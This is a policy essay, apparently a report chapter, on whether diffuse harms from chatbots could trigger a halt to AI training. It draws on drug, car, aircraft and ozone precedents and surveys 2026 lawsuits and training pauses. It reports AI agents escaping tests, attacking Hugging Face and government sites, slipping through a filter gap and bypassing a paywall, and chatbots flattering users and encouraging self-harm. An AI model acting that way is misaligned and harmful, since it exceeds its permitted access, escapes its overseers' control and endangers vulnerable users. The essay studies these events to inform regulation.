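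Graham blamed the delay partly on the FDA's standard of proof, under which a drug already on sale counted as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it wasn't. The studies needed to reach that certainty were often too large to carry out. Under that standard, RotaShield would have stayed in use in July 1999.

The type of harm also affected how easily cases could be traced to the product. Intussusception is rare, and most of the reported cases came within a week of a vaccine dose with a known date. Heart attacks are common among the older people who take painkillers, so no doctor could tell which ones Vioxx had caused. Suicide among chatbot users is much more like the Vioxx case.

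Better use of medical records might have revealed the risk of Vioxx several years sooner. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, searched British records for Vioxx users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure. They compared each patient's use of the drug just before the event with the same patient's use in earlier months, and found that two years of data would have revealed a significant risk. Comparing patients with similar people would have taken three years. But the researchers already knew what to look for, and use of Vioxx was growing, which can inflate the apparent risk when later months are compared with earlier ones. Chatbot use is growing too, so the same bias could affect studies of chatbot harms.

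### Cars, aircraft and the ozone layer

Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to keep watching the road. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises an investigation by NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, for reasons such as missing data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the car hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In the others, the car left the road, either in slippery conditions or after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. Foreseeable misuse seemed to have contributed to at least 13 fatal crashes.

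In December 2023, more than two years after the investigation began, Tesla recalled about two million cars. The recall was a software update that Tesla sent over the air, Teslarati reports. NHTSA then opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked.

NHTSA's summary doesn't estimate how many of these crashes would have happened without Autopilot. The agency argued instead that the crashes resembled each other and that Tesla's system did too little to keep drivers attentive, given how much of the driving it took over. This is close to the argument from evidence, and it allowed the regulator to act without that estimate, though the action led to a repair rather than a ban.

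Aviation regulators acted much faster on the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the model within days of the second crash. It stayed out of service in the United States for twenty months. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, or about 346 every two and a half hours, but no government responds by taking cars off the road.

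Dread explains part of this difference, but the regulators also had good statistical reasons. Airlines were flying fewer than 400 of the new planes. If a fleet that small was expected to have, say, 0.1 fatal crashes by then, the chance of two or more was about 0.5%. The two planes had also behaved similarly before they crashed, which suggested a shared cause, and investigators later found one in the flight-control software. Road deaths have many causes and change little from year to year, so they look more like a standing condition. Most airline passengers could also fly on another type of plane, whereas a country could not function without cars.

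Unlike these decisions, the response to the damaged ozone layer covered a whole industry. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere and let more ultraviolet light through. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which originally required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments reached this agreement before scientists had firmly established the cause of the Antarctic loss. In 1990, with stronger evidence, they agreed to phase the chemicals out.

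Governments restricted CFCs without waiting for a count of victims. Scientists could measure the ozone and explain through chemistry how CFCs destroyed it, even though nobody could have traced a skin cancer to a spray can. An AI trigger could similarly use a measurement taken earlier in the chain of causes, such as the share of test conversations in which a chatbot encourages self-harm. But researchers understand much less about how a conversation leads to an injury. CFCs were also easier to restrict because few companies made them, and the largest expected to sell the substitutes.

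In nearly all these cases, the authorities or the manufacturer stopped or changed a product while research continued. CDC asked for more research on RotaShield's side effect, and the Montreal Protocol encouraged chemists to look for replacements. Unlike these regulators, officials seeking to halt AI development would also need evidence that harm from existing models helps predict harm from models nobody has used yet.

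### Eight questions about an AI incident

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, give the fullest version of their rules for AI incidents. An assessor answers eight questions in order:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Is the AI system within the scope of the rules?
3. Has one of three emergencies occurred? These are expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment, and a developer's inability to correct or shut down its system.
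4. Does the incident belong to a wider pattern?
5. Has there been a recognised type of harm, and was it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does the harm spread across borders in a way that requires countries to work together?
7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others?
8. Was there a near miss that revealed a weakness other systems may share?

The result is an escalation, an alert or no action. An escalation brings in other governments but doesn't stop any company from training a model. A halt trigger could therefore use these rules for counting, but it would need a separate rule to impose the halt.

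In the tests, five of the ten incidents led to escalation. These were the Grok deepfakes, the psychological harm from chatbots, a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, a Russian influence campaign, and an effort to plant Russian propaganda in the data that AI developers train on. An exposed database at a platform for AI agents led to an alert, as did an AI agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code. The assessors discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, because nobody knew whether AI was involved, and a school shooter's violent chats, because ChatGPT had not contributed to the attack. They also discarded the Israeli military's use of AI to choose targets, which would have been the most severe case, because existing rules exclude military systems.

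The fourth question is where the rules group incidents with a shared cause. How close together the incidents must be depends on the type of cause:

| Type of shared cause | Example | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The same model or training data | About 30 days |
| Contextual | Similar companion chatbots from different companies | About 60 days |
| Capability | Different models that all flatter their users | About 90 days |

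On its own, a developer can usually find only the technical causes. Finding the other two would require a central body that sees incidents from several companies. The periods can also be too short. Investigators connected the incidents in the Russian influence campaign months or years after they happened, and the rules have no way to reopen a period that has ended. For chatbots, however, the period never ends because new cases arrive every day.

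The paper gives differing severity ratings for the Grok images, and so gives two explanations of why the case escalated, either combined severity or cross-border harm. The second fits the recorded scores better and is also why the psychological harm escalated. The evidence of cross-border harm was strong for Grok, since regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations. Most confirmed cases of psychological harm, however, were American, and the assessors inferred the international spread from ChatGPT's worldwide use.

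A standing condition therefore triggers the rules either permanently or never. A chatbot with users all over the world always has a route by which harm could cross borders, so the answer to the sixth question is yes from the first day onward. If officials ignore that answer, they have no rule for recognizing when the harm gets worse.

### How banks count recurring failures

The rule for grouping incidents has a working model in European financial law. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) fills in the details of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Minor computer incidents count as one major incident if they meet all of these conditions:

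- they have happened at least twice within six months;
- they have the same apparent root cause;
- together they meet the criteria for a major incident.

Suppose a bank's payment service fails three times in the spring because of the same faulty update. Each failure lasts 50 minutes and affects a different group of 40,000 clients. An incident in a critical service is major if it crosses two of several thresholds, which include more than 100,000 affected clients and more than two hours of downtime. No single failure crosses either threshold, but together the three affect 120,000 clients for two and a half hours, so the bank must report a major incident.

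The regulation groups incidents only if they have the same cause and occur within six months of each other. Gomez and colleagues describe it as requiring only one of these conditions, which is much less strict. Under that version, a bank would have to add together all its faults from a six-month period, even unrelated ones. For AI, the thousand unrelated voice-clone scams would count as a single incident.

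The regulation's preamble explains that recurring incidents can indicate "significant deficiencies and weaknesses" in how a firm manages risk. So the EU already accepts a version of the argument from evidence, at least for banks. Most firms have to check for recurring incidents every month, so the rule doesn't depend on someone happening to notice a pattern. A second regulation from the European Commission (2024) applies much the same rule to other digital services, but adds up only their financial losses.

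DORA would still catch little of the harm from AI if a government copied it unchanged. Each bank adds up only its own incidents, so the rule doesn't combine small failures at fifty banks. The rule also only requires a bank to report to a regulator, and doesn't make it close.

### Tolerances for harm that never stops

For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose a different method, also from finance. Banks always lose some money to fraud, so they set a tolerance for these losses and respond when the losses exceed it or rise unusually fast. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

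The proposal for AI has three steps, and the order matters:

1. Developers and governments agree on categories of harm, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's current ones don't match.
2. Developers measure these harms continuously, instead of publishing an occasional study. They would have to settle how often to measure, how to sample conversations and what to report.
3. Officials set the tolerances. These could cover a sudden rise above the baseline, a sustained increase over a fixed period, or a level that a particular harm must not exceed.

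Gomez and Machado accept in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that provisional definitions would be good enough to start with. Until there are agreed tolerances, each company in effect sets its own by deciding which rates it will tolerate.

A trigger that responds only to changes in the level of harm would treat existing harm as normal. The usual number of road deaths each year, for example, would not set it off. A fixed upper limit deals with this, but it requires someone to state publicly how many injuries are acceptable, which politicians may well prefer not to do.

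### A specimen trigger

The following invented example combines these ideas. It covers self-harm among chatbot users because randomized product changes could provide a baseline.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Harm category | Self-harm injuries that need hospital treatment |
| Data source | A statistics agency links chatbot accounts to hospital records and publishes only totals |
| Baseline | For three months, a random half of users get the new model, and the other half's injury rate on the old model is the baseline |
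| Tolerance | A rate 5% above the baseline, or a combined increase of 10% over all models since monitoring began |
| Confirmation | The roll-out stops for 30 days while independent experts check for errors and compare results between countries |
| Graded response | The developer withdraws or repairs the model. If its next model also fails, it may not release a more capable one. If two developers reach that point within a year, all developers stop training more capable models |
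| Lifting | A developer may release again once a repaired model passes the same test. The general halt ends after twelve months unless governments renew it |

The pause for confirmation follows the example of RotaShield, where waiting did little harm and better evidence was coming. The graded response requires repeated failure before a halt, since a single bad model may only mean that one company made a mistake. A company under a halt could still repair its existing models and so meet the condition for lifting it.

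Suppose that 100 in every 100,000 people need hospital treatment for self-harm each year, and that each group contains 20 million users whose records the agency can link. About 5,000 people in each group would then need treatment during the three months. The standard error of the difference between the groups, on a logarithmic scale, is:

√(1/5,000 + 1/5,000) = 0.02

That is about 2%. If the new model is no worse than the old one, the trial will show an increase of more than 5% less than once in a hundred times. If the new model raises the rate by 10%, the trial will catch it about 99% of the time. (These figures assume one check at the end. Monthly checks would need a sequential test.)

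A 5% tolerance would allow 40,000 extra hospital treatments a year across 800 million users, on top of the roughly 800,000 that would happen anyway. A government that thought this far too many could lower the tolerance to 1%, but it would then need about 480 million users in each group to keep false alarms equally rare. No country's hospital records come close to covering that many people.

The combined limit of 10% is meant to catch gradual deterioration. Without it, five models in a row could each be 4% worse than the one before and pass every test, even though the fifth would be 22% worse than the starting model.

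### Where the specimen holds up and where it fails

**Growth in users.** If the number of users doubles, injuries double in both groups and the difference between their rates stays the same. The trigger therefore won't mistake popularity for danger. But the argument from the sum is about totals, and a 4% increase among 1.6 billion people injures twice as many as the same increase among 800 million. Officials could instead fix the acceptable number of extra injuries, H, and let the tolerance shrink as the service grows:

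tolerance = H / (usual injury rate × number of users)

With H at 40,000, the tolerance is 5% for 800 million users and 2.5% for 1.6 billion. Detecting a 2.5% increase as reliably as a 5% increase would take about four times as many people in the trial.

Reported harm can rise because reporting improves. Reports of harm from RotaShield kept growing after vaccination had largely stopped. In July 1999, CDC knew of 12 infants who had become ill within a week of a RotaShield dose. By mid-October there were 57 confirmed or presumptive cases, according to Relias Media's *Rotavirus Vaccine*. The specimen avoids this problem because hospitals that got better at recording self-harm would do so for both groups.

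Counting treated injuries could make an improved chatbot look more harmful. A model that persuades more injured people to go to hospital would raise the number of treatments while making its users safer. The agency could count only injuries so serious that almost everyone gets treated, but these are rarer, so the trial would have to be larger. It could also check whether deaths fell as treatments rose.

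Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement. The developer has no accounts to link, can't divide users into random groups and can't take the model back. If people moved from ChatGPT to models on their own computers, the measured harm could fall while the real harm stayed the same or grew. A halt might cause such a move.

Governments could partly fix this by requiring developers to offer a model as an online service, and pass the test, before publishing its weights. They could also require large companies that host open-weight models to take part. Neither rule would cover a model whose weights were already public, or a developer in a country that refused to join. Surveys and hospital interviews could give a rough idea of how much harm the trigger was missing.

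Several developers can together exceed a limit on harm that none of them exceeds alone. Suppose five companies have 200 million users each, and each company's new model causes 8,000 extra injuries a year. Each company is 4% above its baseline and passes individually. Together, they cause 40,000 extra injuries, which exceeds the government's industry-wide limit of 30,000. Removing any two companies would bring the total below the limit.

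The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar problem by limiting each country's CFCs based on its own past use, so nobody had to work out whose chemicals had destroyed which part of the ozone layer. An AI version could require each company to reduce its extra injuries by a quarter and halt only those that failed. However, limits based on past harm favor the companies that caused the most. A limit per user, which would be 30 extra injuries per million users in this example, would be fairer, and companies that stayed within it could continue even if others had to halt.

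This works only because each company's trial measures that company's own contribution. Officials can rarely trace fraud losses to a particular model, so for fraud they would have to halt either every developer or none.

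## What diffuse harms have led to so far

No government has a trigger based on total harm, so people who believe that a chatbot harmed them or their children have mostly gone to court. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private lawsuits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and by mid-November ten American states had sued it too. Companies changed features and restricted some users, and a few governments blocked a product. Developers stopped training new models several times in 2026, either because AI agents had escaped from tests or to improve security. None is known to have stopped because of the number of people harmed.

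### Families in court

In the first prominent case, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the companion app Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) explains that the court separated the chatbot's design from the content of its messages, and treated the chatbot as a consumer product where the claims concerned its design, including its default settings and lack of safeguards.

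In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed the app's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states on terms they didn't publish. No jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death, so the case established only that a claim like Garcia's can survive an early motion to dismiss.

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to their complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, about six times as often as he did. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal before he used it, and that he had violated its terms by getting around its safeguards. Even if all these statements are true, a jury would still have to decide whether he would have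 lived without the chatbot, and whether OpenAI should have expected a distressed teenager to get around the safeguards.

Seven more suits followed on November 6, 2025. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a website that tracks AI litigation, lists four that involve suicides and three that concern psychological harm to people who survived. In one of the suicide cases, the family of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and death after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

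In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* says the cases came from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego and raised common questions of law and fact. Five of the eight cases in the motion for coordination involved a death, according to a breakdown quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The people who died were aged 16 to 48, and two were minors.

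Coordination puts many cases before one judge, but it doesn't merge them into one claim. San Francisco Superior Court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists each action separately. The judge will see a pattern that no single family could show, for instance in what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o before releasing it. But however many cases are coordinated, each family still has to prove that ChatGPT caused that family's loss.

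*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, a litigation group, filed four more suits with other lawyers on October 14 and expects them to join the proceeding, which would bring the total to at least 16. One of the four is about the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of Mathias's sessions with ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law (2026) says that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If that is right, his case is harder than most to explain by earlier distress. Two of the other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that ChatGPT made them psychotic. Both are recovering.

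The claims in these October suits include deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide, the crime that California's legislature left off the list in SB 53.

### States and the Federal Trade Commission

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) brings ten counts, including negligence, defective design and public nuisance, and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. It alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides, weakened users' critical thinking and made minors addicted. OpenAI replied, according to the radio station KIOA, that its models had repeatedly urged the people in question to seek real-world support.

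On June 12, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. The states wanted records on how the company keeps users engaged, how ChatGPT treats minors and older people, and how it flatters users, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The Canadian province of British Columbia sued OpenAI in September.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and other users that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. Their examples include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, support for delusions and poor tax advice. They also cite OpenAI's AI agents, which attacked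 other organisations' computers during tests. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Idaho's list of harms ranges from "lost loved ones" to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

OpenAI has a reasonable defence to parts of this. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger protections around subjects such as suicide, and Fortune notes that all the states' allegations may predate it. According to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), the company also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day. But the lawsuits involve the few who talk to it for hours, and the average is a poor guide to their use. A researcher at Common Sense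 Media, which reviews technology for families, also questioned whether OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers.

The company adds that rules should apply to the whole industry. This is a fair point about policy, but it doesn't answer a claim that ChatGPT in particular is defective.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported. Anthropic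 has warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

Consumer protection law can count diffuse harm in a way that state frontier AI laws can't. Under the FTC's 1980 policy on unfair practices, an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people". For a practice to be unfair, consumers must also have had no reasonable way to avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. Florida's complaint relies on almost the same test. A regulator applying this test to a chatbot would therefore have to consider the users it helps as well as those it harms.

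Penalties for diffuse harms can also grow with the number of people affected. Florida can ask for up to $10,000 per willful violation, and it says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If a court counted each of a million users as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. A court might well count far fewer violations.

### What plaintiffs have asked courts to stop

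| Suit | Filed | Main remedies sought | Furthest step requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Texas families against Character.AI | December 2024 | Damages, and taking the app offline until the company fixes it | Withdraw a product |
| Raine against OpenAI | August 2025 | Damages, age checks, parental controls, an end to conversations about methods of self-harm, independent audits | Restrict a product |
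| Florida against OpenAI | June 2026 | Penalties, damages, an end to unlawful practices and to collecting young children's data without parental consent | Restrict a product |
| Eight states against OpenAI | October 2026 | Penalties, damages, changes to ChatGPT and, in some suits, limits on self-improving models | Stop some training |
| Four advocacy groups against five developers | November 12, 2026 | An order against further development | Stop training |
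| California against OpenAI | November 16, 2026 | Penalties, surrender of profits, an end to dangerous testing | Stop some testing |

Most private plaintiffs want money and a safer chatbot. The Shamblin family, for example, asked for conversations to end automatically when a user discusses suicide, and for alerts to emergency contacts. A woman whose stalker had used ChatGPT asked a court to stop OpenAI from providing therapy through ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. The Texas families went further and wanted Character.AI taken down, but only until it was safe.

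Florida asks the court to find that marketing and distributing ChatGPT in the state is a public nuisance, and to end that nuisance. A judge who agreed could in theory order ChatGPT out of the state, though Florida doesn't explicitly ask for that or for OpenAI to stop training models. Florida also argues that OpenAI could have left out the harmful features "while still producing a generative AI chatbot". The state needs an argument like this to show that the design was defective, but the argument also makes a redesign the natural remedy.

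Some of the eight states want something closer to a halt. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of their demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. This restriction would stop only one kind of training, and it responds to a future danger. For the harm that ChatGPT has allegedly done to its users, the states ask for product changes, penalties and damages. They are modeling their approach on the litigation against Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion and add protections for children to Facebook and Instagram but didn't have to close either service.

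Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups made the clearest request for a halt when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), opens with incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. Agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The groups say the companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of such events.

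None of the four incidents came close to the threshold in SB 53. The groups treat them as evidence that developers can't control their models, and then quote the developers' warnings about what more capable models could do. The opening summary of the case doesn't mention chatbot-linked suicides or fraud. The groups may struggle to win, because private plaintiffs under this California law generally have to show that they lost money or property, and the catastrophe the groups fear hasn't happened.

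California's own suit concerns the most serious of these failures. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the state's figures of about 700 agents and roughly 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* stresses that this was not an isolated incident, since OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times.

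The 80 incidents are cumulative in a sense, but they involve lost control rather than injuries to people. They also don't give a failure rate, because the number of tests is missing. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), the state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the risky activities. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had found.

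### Changed features and restricted users

OpenAI's quickest response to diffuse harm came in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering, and returned ChatGPT users to an earlier version. The company later explained that it had started rewarding the model for answers that users gave a thumbs up, which weakened another training signal that had been limiting flattery. Some testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because it did well in automated tests and in trials with a small group of users.

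GPT-4o itself stayed in use much longer. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying users within days because so many complained. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then several families had blamed GPT-4o for a death, but OpenAI said it was retiring the model because only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. The families' lawsuits may have made the decision easier, though nothing OpenAI published suggests that it based the decision on a count of injuries.

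The timing of other changes suggests more clearly that the lawsuits prompted them. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued, and introduced them in late September 2025. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. The company published a blueprint for protecting teenagers on the day the seven November suits were filed, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025). In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, and applying stricter settings to anyone who seemed to be under 18.

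Whether these changes reduced self-harm is unknown, because nobody seems to have published a comparison of injuries before and after. By OpenAI's own measurements, its models give acceptable answers more often than they did, but outside checks have been less favourable. Chakarian reported that the safeguards had failed to alert parents. Common Sense Media found in October 2026 that some protections in ChatGPT for Teens didn't work as intended, and urged OpenAI to limit the chatbot to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe version. Steven Adler, who used to lead part of OpenAI's safety work, has questioned whether the company has fixed the mental health problems.

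Character.AI made a larger change. In October 2025 it announced that it would limit users under 18 to two hours of open-ended conversation a day, then bar them from it completely from late November, citing news reports and questions from regulators. Fewer than 10% of its users had said they were minors, so the company gave up a small part of its audience and kept its main product for everyone else. Kentucky still sued the company in January 2026, partly over the suicides of a 13-year-old and a 14-year-old, and asked for a permanent injunction, penalties and the company's profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

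The effect of Character.AI's ban is just as uncertain. Minors can lie about their age or switch to other apps, so a drop in the number of minors on Character.AI would be weak evidence that fewer of them were being harmed.

### Three countries block Grok

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the clearest case of many small harms leading governments to stop a product. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

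Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, and Malaysia and the Philippines soon did the same. X first limited image requests to paying subscribers, which critics described as charging for the abuse. It then said it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. All three countries restored access within about three weeks, after receiving assurances about safeguards.

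The volume of images clearly mattered, because no single image would have persuaded a government to block a chatbot. Many of the images were also illegal individually, unlike most conversations with a flattering chatbot. The governments acted without estimating a baseline or deciding how many images were too many. They could see the images on a public website and trace them all to one feature.

The blocks affected only access to Grok in those countries. xAI could still train its next model, and it had announced $20 billion in new funding a few days before Indonesia blocked Grok.

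### The withdrawals and pauses of 2026

On June 12, New York's attorney general served the 42-state subpoena, which requested documents out of concern about harm to users. By contrast, the US Commerce Department used export controls that same day to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

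Export controls exist mainly to protect national security and serve foreign policy, often by keeping a technology away from rival states. Injuries to chatbot users would be an unusual reason to impose them, so accumulated harm probably played no part in the order. This is hard to confirm because the administration has disclosed little about how it decides which models are too dangerous to release. The order also required a withdrawal, not a halt to development.

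OpenAI went further and stopped training twice. The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI announced the second pause on September 25, and that pause ended on October 1, according to California's complaint.

Accounts of what set off the second pause differ slightly. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents on federal websites. In one, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report on OpenAI's announcement in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, describes a different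 incident. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to search for information inside a closed test environment used a gap in the filters to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

OpenAI considered this escape less serious than the earlier one, and no one is known to have been hurt. It still stopped training and evaluating its latest models, and decided not to resume the training run in which the escape occurred. ChatGPT continued to operate as normal for the public. OpenAI promised to resume training and evaluation only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and said it would probably have to pause again.

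These two pauses fit the definition of a halt for as long as they lasted, though only OpenAI took part and it had not announced a trigger in advance. Repetition did matter, since the second pause followed a series of incidents. This resembles a trigger based on a pattern of failures, with a threshold that only OpenAI knew.

During the summer, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and disclosed three in which its models had reached real computer systems outside the test, according to the same newspaper. In response, it moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work, froze some of its training environments and paused training it considered non-essential.

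The delay that Anthropic announced on November 30 resulted from the higher standard of security and alignment that the company had set itself. It also paused general releases to gain time to improve its filters against misuse. Loss of control was at most a background concern, raised by the agent attack that had worried Amodei. Anthropic's stated reasons for the delay did not include suicides, fraud losses or other harm to the public.

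Anthropic's training delay of six weeks or more is longer than OpenAI's second pause, but the company is continuing smaller-scale research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

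## Why the response has stopped short of a halt

OpenAI stopped training in 2026 because its agents had escaped from tests. As far as anyone outside the company knows, it has never stopped training because users had died. Possible explanations are that a halt is the wrong remedy for harm from chatbots already in use, that courts can't easily order one, that scattered harm attracts too little political attention, and that nobody has both the data on the harm and the authority to act on it. All four could be partly true, but they imply different outcomes if the harm got much worse.

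### A halt leaves today's products in use

Because a halt to training leaves released models as they are, it can only prevent harm that the next model would have added:

harm prevented = (harm rate with the new model − harm rate with the old one) × users × time since the planned release

Suppose that current chatbots cause 40,000 extra injuries a year, and that a new model is due in four months and everyone would switch to it at once. A twelve-month halt would have no effect on injuries for the first four months. Over the remaining eight, it would prevent about 6,700 injuries if the new model would have been 25% more harmful, or cause about 6,700 if it would have been 25% less harmful. Changing the existing chatbots to halve the injury rate from the first day would prevent 20,000 injuries over the year.

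| Harm | First few months of a training halt | After a year or more | What could work sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-linked self-harm | No reduction | Depends on whether the next model would have been safer | Changing or withdrawing the chatbot |
| AI-enabled fraud | No reduction | Perhaps slower growth, if scams would have used the new models | Checks on suspicious payments and calls |
| Cyber losses | Little reduction | Probably the largest effect, though defenders would lose better tools too | Patching, and limits on who can use the strongest models |

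A halt would be slow to affect fraud because scammers can already do a great deal with small, free models. Even if every leading developer stopped, free models could keep improving until they matched the best ones in use when the halt began. Cyberattacks depend more on what the strongest models can do. A halt would give firms time to fix known flaws before a new model found thousands more, although existing models would keep finding them.

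A halt could delay safer models, but this risk is easy to exaggerate. OpenAI's reported improvements in how ChatGPT responds to suicidal users came from updating its models, and a halt on more capable models would still allow that kind of retraining. The delay would matter if a safety improvement, such as noticing danger that builds up over a long conversation, required a more capable model.

Supporters of a halt can reply that new capabilities create new ways to do harm. The Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and switched on by default, drew users further into conversation and simulated a personal connection. Voice could have a similar effect. But a company can turn off memory or voice without stopping training, so these examples mostly support changing the product. The argument is stronger for agents, because their ability to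 act for hours without supervision comes largely from training.

Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October also accuse it of rushing from one model release to the next without enough safety testing. If haste caused the harms, slower releases are a fitting remedy. Repeated failures may also be evidence about how the next model will behave, whether or not a halt would help current users.

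The pauses of 2026 support this explanation. OpenAI's agents escaped during training and testing, so stopping those activities dealt directly with the problem. For the same reason, Iowa's suit has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for lack of demand, months after families began to blame it for deaths. If companies simply chose the remedy that fitted the harm, OpenAI would probably have withdrawn the model soon after the blame began. A halt's poor fit with the harm can explain why developers didn't stop training, but not why a better-fitting remedy, withdrawing the model, took so long.

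### What courts can count, and what they can order

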